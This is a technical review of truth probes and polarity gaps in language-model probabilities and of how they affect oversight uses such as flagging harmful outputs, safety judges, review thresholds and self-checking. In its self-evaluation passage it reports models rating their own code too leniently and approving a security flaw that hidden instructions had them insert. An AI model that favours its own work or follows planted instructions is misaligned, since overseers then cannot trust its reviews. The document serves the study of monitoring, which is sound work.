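Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and statements whose activations lie further along it get higher probabilities.

Researchers usually find the weights by training the probe on statements labeled true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a simpler method. They subtracted the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones and used the difference as w. In the larger models they tested, this probe was about as accurate as a trained one. Shifting a model's activations along this probe's direction also usually changed the model's answers more than shifting them along a trained probe's direction.

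Most studies score probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, random guessing 0.5, and an exactly reversed ranking 0. AUROC does not measure calibration or coherence. A probe that gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8 has an AUROC of 1, but its polarity gap on every complement pair is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

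### Contrast-Consistent Search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that looks for a truth direction without using labels. CCS trains a probe using the polarity gap as the training signal. It turns each yes/no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", exactly one of which is true. It then subtracts the average activations of all texts with the same ending from each text's activations, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word.

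If p and n are the probe's probabilities that the "Yes" text and the "No" text are true, training minimizes the average of

(p + n − 1)² + min(p, n)².

The first term is the squared polarity gap. The second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input, which would make the gap zero. This term is 0.25 when p and n are both 0.5, and 0 when one is 1 and the other is 0. The trained probe's final estimate is (p + 1 − n) / 2, the averaged estimate from earlier sections.

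This loss is itself biased toward "no". If a probe can't distinguish the two texts and must give both the same probability, the loss is lowest when that probability is 0.4, which makes the gap −0.2. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) describes the loss as having an unmotivated downward bias and uses a symmetrized version.

Burns and colleagues compared CCS with the models' own answers on ten datasets. Averaged over five older models, including T5 and GPT-J, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time and the models' answers 62.8 percent. About half of this difference came from the models' tendency to favor one answer over the other. Moving the threshold so that each answer came up half the time raised their accuracy to 67.2 percent. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7 percent.

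When a prompt misled UnifiedQA by starting with a series of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

However, the loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and kept the higher accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can also give perfectly coherent answers and have a loss of zero when its answers are unrelated to the truth. The probe could track any yes/no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of letters, by answering p = 1 and n = 0 when the question has the property and p = 0 and n = 1 when it doesn't.

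The proof shows only that such probes exist, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested what CCS finds in practice. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about movie reviews and probed Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. The probes' accuracy at classifying reviews as positive or negative fell to chance, and many of them separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt stated at random that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes classified the prompts by Alice's opinion. CCS seems to find whatever feature stands out most. They also note that a simpler method, which uses the main direction of variation between the paired texts and has no consistency term, is about 97 percent as effective as CCS.

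### Why a probe can read "not" backwards

Training a probe with labels establishes which end of its scale means "true", but the probe may still fail on negated statements. In 2023, B. A. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann examined truth probes that other researchers had trained with labels. According to Marks and Tegmark, those probes failed on statements containing "not", and CCS probes had similar problems.

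A likely reason is that truth coincides with other features in affirmative statements. "Paris is in France" is true and names a city and its country, but "Paris is not in France" names the same pair and is false. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish truth from this kind of association. The probability of the text is another such feature. For statements about cities, the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to the text correlated with truth at 0.85 when the statements were affirmative and at −0.63 when they were negated.

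In 2024 Lennart Bürger and colleagues proposed that a model's activations contain two separate directions. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let c be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The activations are then roughly

h = average + τG + τcP,

where G is the general truth direction and P is what they call the polarity-sensitive truth direction. ("Polarity" here means whether the sentence is negated.) The product τc is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so P acts like the association between city and country.

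Suppose G and P are at right angles. A probe trained on affirmative statements will point along G + P, and its score for a negated statement will be

τ(|G|² − |P|²),

apart from a constant. If G is longer, the probe ranks negated statements correctly. If P is longer, it ranks them backwards, and if the two are equally long it can't rank them at all.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) gives a simple way to find both directions. The researcher takes the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, once for affirmative statements and once for negated ones. The sum of the two differences points along G, and the affirmative difference minus the negated one points along P. Summing removes the effect of "not", much as averaging two answers removes a constant bias toward "yes".

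Training on both affirmative and negated statements has a similar effect. Marks and Tegmark found that adding negated statements about cities to the training data improved their probes, mainly on negated statements about Spanish words. It also made the probe's direction more effective at changing the model's answers. In LLaMA-2-13B, adding this direction to the activations of false statements moved the answers 85 percent of the way to those for true statements, compared with 77 percent for a direction from affirmative statements alone. But for comparisons of numbers, adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements reduced the figure from 71 to 26 percent.

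*Social Priors* (2026) used Bürger's method to fit a general truth direction to Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model. The direction had an AUROC of 1.0 among affirmative statements and 1.0 among negated ones.

### The choice of model and layer

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argued that Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed the probes for a weakness in the models. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, then tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every topic in Llama-2-7B. They succeeded on four in Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, on five in Llama-3.1-70B, and on all six in its instruction-trained version. Bao and colleagues concluded that more capable models represent truth more consistently. However, they set a low standard by counting any AUROC above 0.5 (chance level) as success, and they probed only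 one layer in each model.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that how well a probe handles negated statements depends heavily on the layer. They trained a probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on affirmative statements about cities. From layer 4 onward, the probes ranked true statements of this kind above false ones almost perfectly. But on negated statements, the AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, the probes ranked negated statements correctly.

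The relative strength of G and P changed along with this. At layer 7, P explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and G about 10 percent. At layer 12 they explained about 33 percent each, and by layer 16 G was stronger. Bao and colleagues had probed the two Llama-3.1-8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to where G overtakes P, so their mixed result for these models may be due to the layer as much as to the model. Marks and Tegmark had seen a similar progression in LLaMA-2-13B, where the truth directions for affirmative and negated statements were opposed in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

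The early layers of Llama-3.1-8B do register the word "not". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found a direction in these layers that separates a phrase from its negation. In *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), probes in the middle layers of several multilingual models classified sentences as negated or not with perfect accuracy. However, the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B don't seem to represent the result of combining "not" with the fact.

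Choosing a good layer doesn't make a probe reliable in general. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth direction for simple facts became nearly perpendicular to the original, though adding only the question changed it little. Probes trained on the bare statements did much worse on the full prompt at some layers. Statements that require counting were harder still. Probes trained and tested on claims about how many of five cities are in a given country reached an AUROC of only about 0.82.

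### Base models that answer as if "not" were missing

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their chat versions. The test used 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", which the models had to label true or false. The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. Laubrock reports d′, a measure from psychology, and the table gives the equivalent AUROC.

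| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Gemma base models gave "True" and "False" less than a third of their total probability, so their scores are less certain. OLMo 2 and Apertus are the clearest cases. Both base models answered "False" almost every time, but that lean can't explain Apertus's score of 0.27, because shifting every statement equally toward "False" leaves their ranking unchanged. Apertus gave "True" more probability, relative to "False", for false statements than for true ones, as if the "not" were missing. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, corrected both models.

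Laubrock concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements but did not use it correctly. The perfect probe scores are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The probes were trained only on negated statements, which are always false when the city and country belong together. A probe could therefore score perfectly by detecting the association between city and country and reversing it, even if the model had never applied "not" to the fact.

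Another of Laubrock's tests makes this plausible. In the base models, probes trained on affirmative statements usually ranked false negated statements above true ones, with an AUROC of 0.18 for OLMo 2 and 0.16 for Apertus. After fine-tuning, these figures rose to 0.69 and 0.98. The base models clearly encoded the geographical facts, but it's unclear whether they also encoded which negated statements were true. A probe trained on both kinds of statement would be a better test.

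Laubrock got more direct evidence by copying the fine-tuned model's activations for certain tokens at one layer into the base model and measuring how much the base model's answers improved. In OLMo 2, copying the statement's activations at layer 12 produced 82 percent of the full improvement. In Apertus, the statement's activations never produced more than 23 percent, while those of the tokens after it, such as "Answer:", produced 96 percent at layer 10. Fine-tuning therefore changed how OLMo 2 represents a negated statement, but in Apertus it mostly changed how the model processes the tokens after the statement. The statement's activations produced at most 45 percent of the improvement in Gemma 3 12B and 19 percent in Gemma 3 4B.

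Post-training doesn't always bring a model's answers closer to what a probe can read from its activations. Post-training made the same models' answers worse on average when they had to judge whether a person or an AI wrote German texts. The fine-tuning data for OLMo 2 and Apertus contained thousands of requests to judge statements true or false, but Laubrock found none to judge who wrote a text.

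### When the question is negated instead of the statement

Evaluators who ask both "Is A true?" and "Is A not true?" often negate the question rather than the claim. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, tested this with four models (Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B). Each model answered questions from mathematics, general knowledge, science and trivia datasets. The researchers then asked it "Is the proposed answer correct?" or "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" They trained an ordinary probe on the first question, using final-layer activations from just before the model's reply, and applied it unchanged to the second. The table gives the average AUROC for telling correct answers from incorrect ones, counting "no" to the second question as a judgment that the answer is correct.

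| | "Correct?" | "Incorrect?" |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own reply | 0.788 | 0.665 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.815 | 0.650 |
| Probe with expression directions removed | 0.818 | 0.802 |
| Probe trained on the question being asked | 0.815 | 0.805 |

The ordinary probe lost slightly more accuracy than the model's own replies did, but the two often failed in different places. On trivia, reversing the question barely changed the score of Qwen2.5-14B's replies (0.855 on one question and 0.853 on the other), but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.859 to 0.174. For Qwen2.5-7B, the replies' score fell from 0.838 to 0.432, while the probe's fell only to 0.684.

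This makes sense if the final layer mainly encodes the word the model is about to write. The probe was trained on the first question, where activations leading to "yes" mean a correct answer. On the second question, a model that handles the negation will be about to write "no" for the same correct answer, so the probe misclassifies it. If the model responds as though the "in-" in "incorrect" were missing, its reply is wrong but the probe still works. A probe on the final layer can therefore be least accurate for the models that handle negation best.

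### Removing the directions tied to negation

Jang and colleagues corrected the probe in three steps.

1. They gave the model the same input with two different instructions and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The input was identical, so any difference came from the instruction.
2. They repeated this for many inputs, subtracted the average difference, and found the few directions in which the remaining differences varied most. There were typically eight, which together they call the expression subspace.
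3. They removed from the probe's weights whatever part lay along those directions.

Some of the instruction pairs differed only in the form of the reply, such as yes/no, true/false or letters. Others paired a question with its negation, but only for two other tasks, judging whether one statement follows from another and judging whether a response is safe. The question "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" was not used to find the directions, so it was a fair test of the method.

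Bürger's equation may explain why no labels are necessary. Here τ is the model's judgment of the proposed answer, and c is the form of the question. Subtracting the activations for "incorrect?" from those for "correct?" leaves a constant plus 2τP. Once the average difference is removed, the differences vary only along P, so the researcher can find P without knowing τ for any input. Real activations are more complicated. Removing the single strongest negation direction raised the median AUROC on "incorrect?" from 0.694 to 0.792, and removing three raised it to 0.806. When the instructions made "no" mean correct, removing one direction raised it only from 0.690 to 0.719, while removing three raised it to 0.770.

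The same correction worked for the other two tasks when the researchers left out those tasks' own negated questions. It raised the probe's AUROC on the negated question from 0.504 to 0.827 for judging whether one statement follows from another, and from 0.480 to 0.891 for judging safety.

The search for directions needs no labels, but the probe must still be trained on correct labels or the model's own replies. A simpler method for evaluators who have labels is to train one probe on letter replies, with "A" meaning correct in half the examples and "B" in the other half. This probe scored 0.794 on the "incorrect?" question, almost as well as the corrected probe.

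Reading an earlier layer also avoids most of the problem. The ordinary probe scored 0.786 on "correct?" and 0.783 on "incorrect?" at half the network's depth, but 0.813 and 0.632 at 90 percent of the depth. Together with the results of Poulis and colleagues, this makes the middle layers the best place to start. Layers before the middle may not yet have combined a "not" in the statement with the fact, and later layers are already preparing to output a particular word.

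Jang and colleagues also studied cases where a model contradicts itself. They trained a probe to predict the model's replies to "correct?", removed the expression directions, and applied it to activations recorded during "incorrect?". The corrected probe predicted the replies to "correct?" with a median AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.354 for the uncorrected probe. On inputs where the two replies contradicted each other, the corrected probe scored 0.953. The judgment behind the reply to "correct?" was apparently still present when the model contradicted it. For these models, then, many contradictions probably arise when the model expresses its judgment, and the reply to the negated question is less trustworthy, though the judgment itself may be factually wrong.

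### Telling a bad representation from a bad readout

An evaluator can find where a contradiction arises by training a probe on both polarities, trying several layers, and scoring each polarity separately. If the probe scores well on both but the model's answers don't, the fault is in the readout, the process that turns the internal state into an answer. For example, on the same negated question about trivia, the corrected probe scored 0.835 and Qwen2.5-7B's replies scored 0.432. The attention heads that favor the word "No" are one of several possible causes of a readout fault. Rewording the question or changing the reply format may be enough to fix it.

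If no probe works on both polarities at any layer, the fault is probably in the representation, and rewording the question is less likely to help. This conclusion is less certain because a linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form. None of the models above has clearly failed such a test. Llama-2-7B comes closest, but Bao and colleagues trained its probes only on affirmative statements and read only one layer. The OLMo 2 base model also seems to have a fault in its representation, because replacing the statement's activations was enough to correct most of its answers.

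A probe that passes this test still provides only a ranking. To use its output as a confidence score, the evaluator has to calibrate it on labeled examples of both polarities and then measure its polarity gap, as with the model's own answers.

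## Deciding which oversight uses of the probabilities hold

People use a model's probabilities to flag harmful outputs, choose which cases a person should review, grade answers and check the model's own claims. Ranking cases by suspicion requires only that worse cases get higher probabilities, but deciding whether a person should review a particular case requires a probability that is roughly accurate near the cutoff. A polarity gap can therefore make review decisions unreliable without changing the ranking.

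### One case, two decisions

Suppose a company uses a model to check whether messages break its rules, and sends a message to a person if the chance of a violation is at least 0.20. For one message, the model gives 0.10 to "this is a violation" and 0.40 to "this is not a violation", which implies a 0.60 chance of a violation. The gap is 0.10 + 0.40 − 1 = −0.50. The message gets through if the company uses the 0.10 from the first statement, but goes to a person if it uses the 0.60 implied by the second. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities were often low for both a statement and its denial.

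The threshold of 0.20 comes from comparing the cost of a review, r, with the cost of a missed violation, m. If the true chance of a violation is q, skipping the review costs qm on average. If the reviewer always recognizes a violation, a review is worthwhile when qm is greater than r, which means q must be greater than r/m. If a review costs $20 and a missed violation costs $100, the threshold is 0.20. If the reviewer recognizes only 80 percent of violations, a review prevents an average loss of only 0.8qm, and the threshold rises to 0.25.

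In this example, the wording determines whether a person reviews the message whenever a miss costs between about 1.7 and 10 times as much as a review. If a miss costs 50 times as much, the threshold is 0.02 and both wordings send the message to a person. In general, the two wordings lead to different decisions when the threshold lies between p and 1 − n, an interval as wide as the gap. A large gap doesn't always change the decision. With p = 0.95 and n = 0.45, the gap is 0.40, but both wordings put the chance of a violation far above a threshold of 0.20. An evaluator should therefore count how often the wordings lead to different decisions at the threshold the program will use.

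The averaged estimate of 0.35 would lead to a review, but checking whether that is the right decision requires labelled cases to measure how often cases with two such answers are violations. If only 5 percent are, each $20 review prevents an average loss of $5.

### Sorting the uses

| Use | Effect of a constant lean | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking cases under one fixed wording | None, apart from ties at 0 or 1 | Holds if errors don't vary much from case to case |
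| Threshold tuned on labelled cases in the same wording | The tuned threshold absorbs it | Holds until the cases change |
| Threshold calculated from costs alone | Too many or too few reviews | Fails without calibration |
| Computing P(unsafe) as 1 − P(safe) | The result is off by the gap | Fails |
| Moving a threshold to another wording | The threshold is off by the gap | Fails |
| Ranking cases that had different wordings | The wording affects the order | Fails |
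| Comparing models on one wording | It favors models whose lean suits the questions | Fails |

A team that reviews the 50 most suspicious cases each day needs only a ranking. A lean of +0.10 in every case turns chances of 0.30 and 0.40 into 0.40 and 0.50, so the order stays the same. But if the error is +0.15 for the first case and −0.05 for the second, the probabilities become 0.45 and 0.35, and the less suspicious case ranks first. Subtracting the same amount from both can't restore the order.

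Tuning a threshold can compensate for an unnoticed bias. If a model understates every probability by 0.08, tuning on labelled examples will put the cutoff for a true probability of 0.20 at 0.12. This stops working if the cases change, since yes/no bias tends to be larger on close calls than on clear ones. The share of violations can also change. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. In one of them, on detecting alignment failures, Jev's calibration error was 0.047 when all the benchmarks were pooled, but the median error on individual benchmarks was 0.168. Pooling hid the fact that Jev's average probability was too high on some benchmarks and too low on others.

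The remaining uses fail because they compare probabilities from differently worded questions. In a simple example, a model lowers every "yes" probability by 0.10, and two messages each have a 0.30 chance of being unsafe. Asked whether the first message is unsafe, the model answers 0.20. Asked whether the second is safe, it answers 0.60, which implies a 0.40 chance that it is unsafe. A ranking that mixes the two wordings places the second message well above the first, although both are equally likely to be unsafe. Similarly, a threshold of 0.20 tuned on the "unsafe" question would have to be 0.40 for the unsafe probability implied by the "safe" question. Li and colleagues note that TypeSafe itself advises against using a threshold tuned on one question format for another.

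Subtracting the probability from 1 is harmless if every case gets the "safe" question and the team only ranks the results. Averaging across both wordings also works here if the model answers both questions about every case. The average is 0.30 for each message, which is correct.

Comparisons between models are fragile because a lean can change which model scores best, as with models X and Y in the scoring example. A benchmark that reports the percentage of a model's outputs that a judge calls harmful is also fragile, because a lean can push many borderline outputs across the cutoff even if it doesn't change the judge's ranking.

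### Typed decision models that ignore "Is it false that"

Averaging assumes that the model responds to the negation. In October 2026, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* reported a test of four open models with Jev's kind of interface, three called LAYA and one called VON. They have 322 to 421 million parameters, far fewer than most chat models. The researchers put "Is it false that" in front of about 2,000 yes/no questions from seven tasks, such as judging whether a contract clause is unfair. They then reversed the returned probabilities, so a model that understood the prefix would make the same decision about each case as before.

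| Model | Accuracy, original question | Accuracy, "Is it false that...?" | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | 64% | 36% | 98% |
| LAYA-EN | 66% | 35% | 98% |
| LAYA-ML | 64% | 37% | 97% |
| VON | 74% | 26% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 56% | 41% | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69% | 28% | 80% |

Each typed model's two accuracies add up to about 100 percent, as they would if the model gave the same answer to both questions and only the correct answer changed. A program that asked "Is it false that the request is authorized?" would approve the unauthorized requests. Telling the models to pay attention to the question's polarity made almost no difference to the typed models, but it raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model, from 28 to 35 percent.

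If a model ignores the negation completely, n equals p. The averaged estimate is then (p + 1 − p) / 2 = 0.5 for every case, so asking both questions and averaging the answers destroys all the information in the original answer. If the model ignores the negation in a constant share u of cases, the averaged estimate is

s = 0.5 + (1 − u)(p − 0.5).

With u = 0.8, a probability of 0.9 becomes 0.58. The ranking survives, but a threshold tuned on the original question doesn't.

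Jev behaved quite differently when Li and colleagues asked "Is it true that the label is not X?", and clearly responded to the negation. Its mean absolute gap was only 0.064. If it had ignored the "not", the mean gap would have been about 0.67, twice the average distance of its answers from 0.5 (0.337).

The two results are compatible because the tests used different models and questions. The October test did not include Jev, whose size and design are not public. It put the negation before the whole question, while Li and colleagues put "not" inside the statement. They also defined three labels in every question and told the model that exactly one applied. Any of these differences could matter, and finding out which ones do would require testing both wordings on both kinds of model with the same cases. Until then, neither Jev's small gap nor the open models' failure is evidence of whether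 Jev handles "Is it false that" correctly.

The prefix was also the least harmful of the negated wordings that Hasan and colleagues tested on 29 chat models. A wording that works for one type of model can therefore be the worst choice for another, so an evaluator has to test it on the model that will do the reviewing.

### When "yes" has an unusual definition

Typed decision models let developers define each option, so they could try to reverse a question's polarity by redefining "yes" instead of rewording the question. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* on 1,200 decisions of the kind oversight programs make, such as whether a person should inspect an agent's work or a security alert. Normally "yes" came with a definition such as "A human should inspect this run" and "no" with one such as "No human attention is warranted". The researchers then swapped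 the definitions and changed nothing else. A model that follows the definitions should choose the same definition as before, which means its answer should switch between "yes" and "no".

After the swap, Jev chose a different definition in 32.5 percent of cases when the options were called "no" and "yes", but in only 2.1 percent when they were called 0 and 1. Repeating identical requests changed at most 1.3 percent of decisions, so chance can't explain the effect. Jev's AUROC fell from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

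One of the LAYA models did worse, changing 76.9 percent of its decisions. Its AUROC fell from 0.938 to 0.232, so it mostly ranked cases that needed no attention above those that did, and changing the threshold cannot correct that order.

These requests are odd because the option's name contradicts its definition, and a person might also be unsure which to follow. The test still matters for oversight because a confidence threshold doesn't catch the resulting errors. In *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, one LAYA model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 under ordinary names, but only 0.24 when names and definitions conflicted. A program that accepted confident answers and escalated the rest would have accepted many of the wrong answers and sent many of the right ones to people.

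The answers of these open models depend on the option names when the code includes those names in the input. LAYA's code writes each option's name before its definition, while VON's code passes on only the definition. Removing the names from LAYA's input made its answers completely independent of them, and adding the names to VON's input made its answers depend on them. However, VON answered as if "Is it false that" were absent, just as LAYA did, so removing the option names doesn't fix negated questions.

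Neutral names such as A and B are a good remedy when the definitions contain the rule. They raised one LAYA model's accuracy on customer-service decisions from 74 to 89 percent. On ordinary classification tasks, where the usual names are informative, they lowered it from 85 to 80 percent.

### Safety judges

A safety judge is a model that decides whether a request or a reply is harmful. Its verdicts depend noticeably on how the question is worded. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one judge, Claude Sonnet, was given 12 versions of its instructions, and the share of DeepSeek V3's replies it called harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent. Most of the variation across the six tested models came from rephrasing instructions that had the same structure and framing. None of the reported comparisons isolates the effect of polarity.

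Frontier judges seem steadier under smaller changes. *Jagged Judges* (Meta, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by repeating each request, adding random characters to the instructions, and reversing the order of two opposing arguments. On average, these changes reversed or substantially moved 2 to 9 percent of a model's verdicts, even though the cases were deliberately chosen to be uncertain. The safety judges chose between "safe" and "unsafe", and none of the changes reversed the question. A polarity test on the same judges would have to change clearly more than 2 to 9 percent of verdicts before one could blame polarity rather than general instability.

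Judges also respond weakly to changes in what "unsafe" means. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) gave 13 judges safety policies that departed from the usual ones, such as one that declared sexual content acceptable. The judges mostly kept to the boundary they had learned in training. They did use new information, such as an explanation of recent slang, when they had no strong prior. This resembles the problem with option names, since a familiar word seems to outweigh the definition in the prompt. But the study changed the policy, not the polarity of the question.

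None of these three studies compared a judge's answers to "Is this safe?" and "Is this unsafe?" on the same cases, so they don't show how large a safety judge's polarity gap is. Results from fact-checking or moral dilemmas are not a substitute for that measurement. The closest evidence is from Jang and colleagues, whose probes did no better than chance on safety when the question was negated, but those probes were classifiers reading the activations of four small models.

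Anyone who runs such a test should first check that the policy has no borderline category between "safe" and "unsafe". Alloula and colleagues avoided this problem by labeling every combination of topic and severity as one or the other.

### Models that check their own answers

P(True), the probability a model gives to its own answer being correct, can help modestly in ranking answers. *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) reports its AUROC on general, academic and medical questions as 0.62 to 0.71 for GPT-4.1 and 0.57 to 0.67 for Ministral-3-3B, a much smaller model that gave far fewer correct answers. A reviewer with limited time would find somewhat more errors by starting with the answers with the lowest P(True) than by choosing at random.

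The researchers call AUROC "calibration", but it measures only how well P(True) ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. They asked only whether the answer was correct, and option A always stood for the affirmative answer. A preference for the letter A, or the tendency to affirm that Huang found in GPT-5.6-Luna, could inflate every P(True) without changing the AUROC. Their results therefore support ranking answers by P(True) under this wording, but not accepting every answer with a P(True) above 0.8.

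Even the ranking depends on measuring the right token. Guo and colleagues found with trivia questions that the default P(True) in the lm-polygraph library can measure the probability of "True" where the model is likely to write something else. On multiple-choice exam questions, three Qwen3 models often began with C or D, the letters of options in the original question, although the only permitted answers were (A) True and (B) False. The default score ranked answers no better than chance. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the AUROC to 0.66. The default is active in 23 of the library's 30 configurations, so evaluators should check it before they compare polarities.

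A model can also be too lenient because the work is its own. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge code and other actions, presented either in a new conversation as text from the user or in the conversation as something the model had just done. The models gave better ratings when the action was presented as their own. In a new conversation, their ratings of code separated working from failing patches almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99, but the AUROC fell to 0.89 when a model wrote and rated a patch in the same reply. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch with a security flaw that hidden instructions had told it to add.

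Khullar and colleagues did not reverse their questions, but their results suggest that models' bias toward their own work isn't a polarity problem. The models rated their own patches higher for correctness and lower for risk, so the bias favored the patch rather than high numbers. If the bias doesn't depend on polarity, averaging over two wordings would not remove it, and moving the review to a new conversation is the better remedy. The bias was weaker on actions that other models or people had produced, so a threshold tuned on a fixed set of such examples may be too lax for a model reviewing its own work.

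### The case that the problem is manageable

Most of these failures come from changing the wording between tuning a threshold and using it, which a developer can avoid by keeping the wording fixed. A program typically sends the model one question, in one form, millions of times, and a few hundred labelled cases can show where to set the threshold.

The best evidence for this view comes from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026). They had Jev decide which of two answers was better and sent the uncertain cases to GPT-6 Astra, a stronger and much more expensive model. They fixed the confidence threshold before the test. On 1,610 new pairs, this combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone and cost 41 percent as much.

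They then tried the procedure on two new kinds of material, using 100 labelled examples of each to set the threshold. It matched GPT-6 Astra's accuracy exactly on 570 pairs, but it had to escalate 74 percent of them and saved only a quarter of the cost. Setting the threshold cautiously, by using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the best estimate, cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45 to about 5 percent.

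*JEV-as-a-Judge* reversed the order of the two answers rather than the question's polarity, but the tests are similar. Jev changed its choice on 95 of 1,850 pairs, and its confidence was 0.9 or higher on only three of those. Escalating pairs with confidence below 0.9 would have caught nearly all the contradictions. Jev's polarity gaps followed a similar pattern.

Asking both questions also adds little cost if the model is cheap. In these tests, Jev cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgments and GPT-6 Astra, the stronger model, cost $12.18, so asking Jev a second question would cost less than half a percent of what a GPT-6 Astra judgment costs. For a large reasoning model, though, the second question doubles an already substantial bill.

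This optimism has limits even in common cases. Jev's confidence was worse at spotting errors when the wrong answer was the more elaborately written one (an AUROC of 0.76 instead of 0.84). On prose with no reference text, all the judges were close to chance but still confident. The stronger judge may also make the same mistakes as Jev. Tang and Zheng describe a grading study in which other models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96 percent of their verdicts on its most confident errors.

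### Rare and serious failures

Calibration on local examples works well when violations are common, but oversight often targets events that are rare and serious. If one case in 1,000 is a violation, a random sample of 100 cases has a 90 percent chance of containing none. Finding 20 violations would mean labeling about 20,000 randomly chosen cases. Even if a threshold caught all 20, the true share of violations it misses could be as high as 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

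Labels from normal use don't solve this. People mostly review cases the model has flagged, so violations with low scores rarely get a label, and the records make the threshold look better than it is. A team can write artificial violations or collect old ones to tune the threshold, but these may differ from the cases it will meet.

High stakes also lower the threshold into the range where the probabilities are least reliable. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a review, the threshold is 0.001. Jev reports probabilities to two decimals and never below 0.01, so without correction, every case would go to a person. Tang and Zheng cite a study of police crash reports in which Jev's average probability for the events in question was 4.8 percent, while human readers found them in 2.7 percent of cases. Recalibrating on labelled reports reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.3, but that study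 had 2,416 human judgments available.

For rare and serious failures, reviewing a fixed number of the highest-ranked cases is easier to defend than using a threshold calculated from costs. Reviewers still need to check a random sample of low-ranked cases to learn which failures the ranking misses.

### The gap as a warning sign

The polarity gap can be measured without labels, so it could help choose which low-scoring cases to check. In the opening example, the company could send a message to a person for review if either wording implies a chance of at least 0.20, which would include the 0.10 case. This rule can only add reviews, and for a model like Qwen3.8-27B it might add a great many.

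There is some evidence that disagreement between two versions of a request reveals errors. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* compared decisions made with meaningful option names and with the letters A and B. For one LAYA model, the two versions disagreed on 19 percent of customer-service decisions. The model's ordinary answer was wrong in 90 percent of those cases, which included 66 percent of all its errors. This comparison changed the option names rather than the polarity, so the polarity gap may be better or worse at revealing errors.

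Disagreement doesn't always warn of errors. VON gave identical answers under both sets of names, so the check flagged none of its decisions, although 15 percent were wrong. A model that can't do the task and gives everyone the same answer may also show no disagreement.

A model that ignores negation causes the opposite problem. Its gap is 2p − 1, which is near zero when its confidence is low and largest when its confidence is high. If people reviewed the cases with the largest gaps first, they would start with the model's most confident answers. On the four open typed models, the "Is it false that" question would have flagged almost every case, whether the model's answer was right or wrong.

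An evaluator can tell which situation applies by plotting the gap against p on a few hundred unlabelled cases. If the points follow the line 2p − 1, the negation has no effect on the model's probabilities and the gap is useless for flagging individual cases. If the gaps are largest near p = 0.5, as they were for Jev, they may add little to what the model's confidence already shows. The gap is most useful when it is large for some confident answers and small for others, but someone still has to label a sample to see whether the flagged answers are wrong more often.

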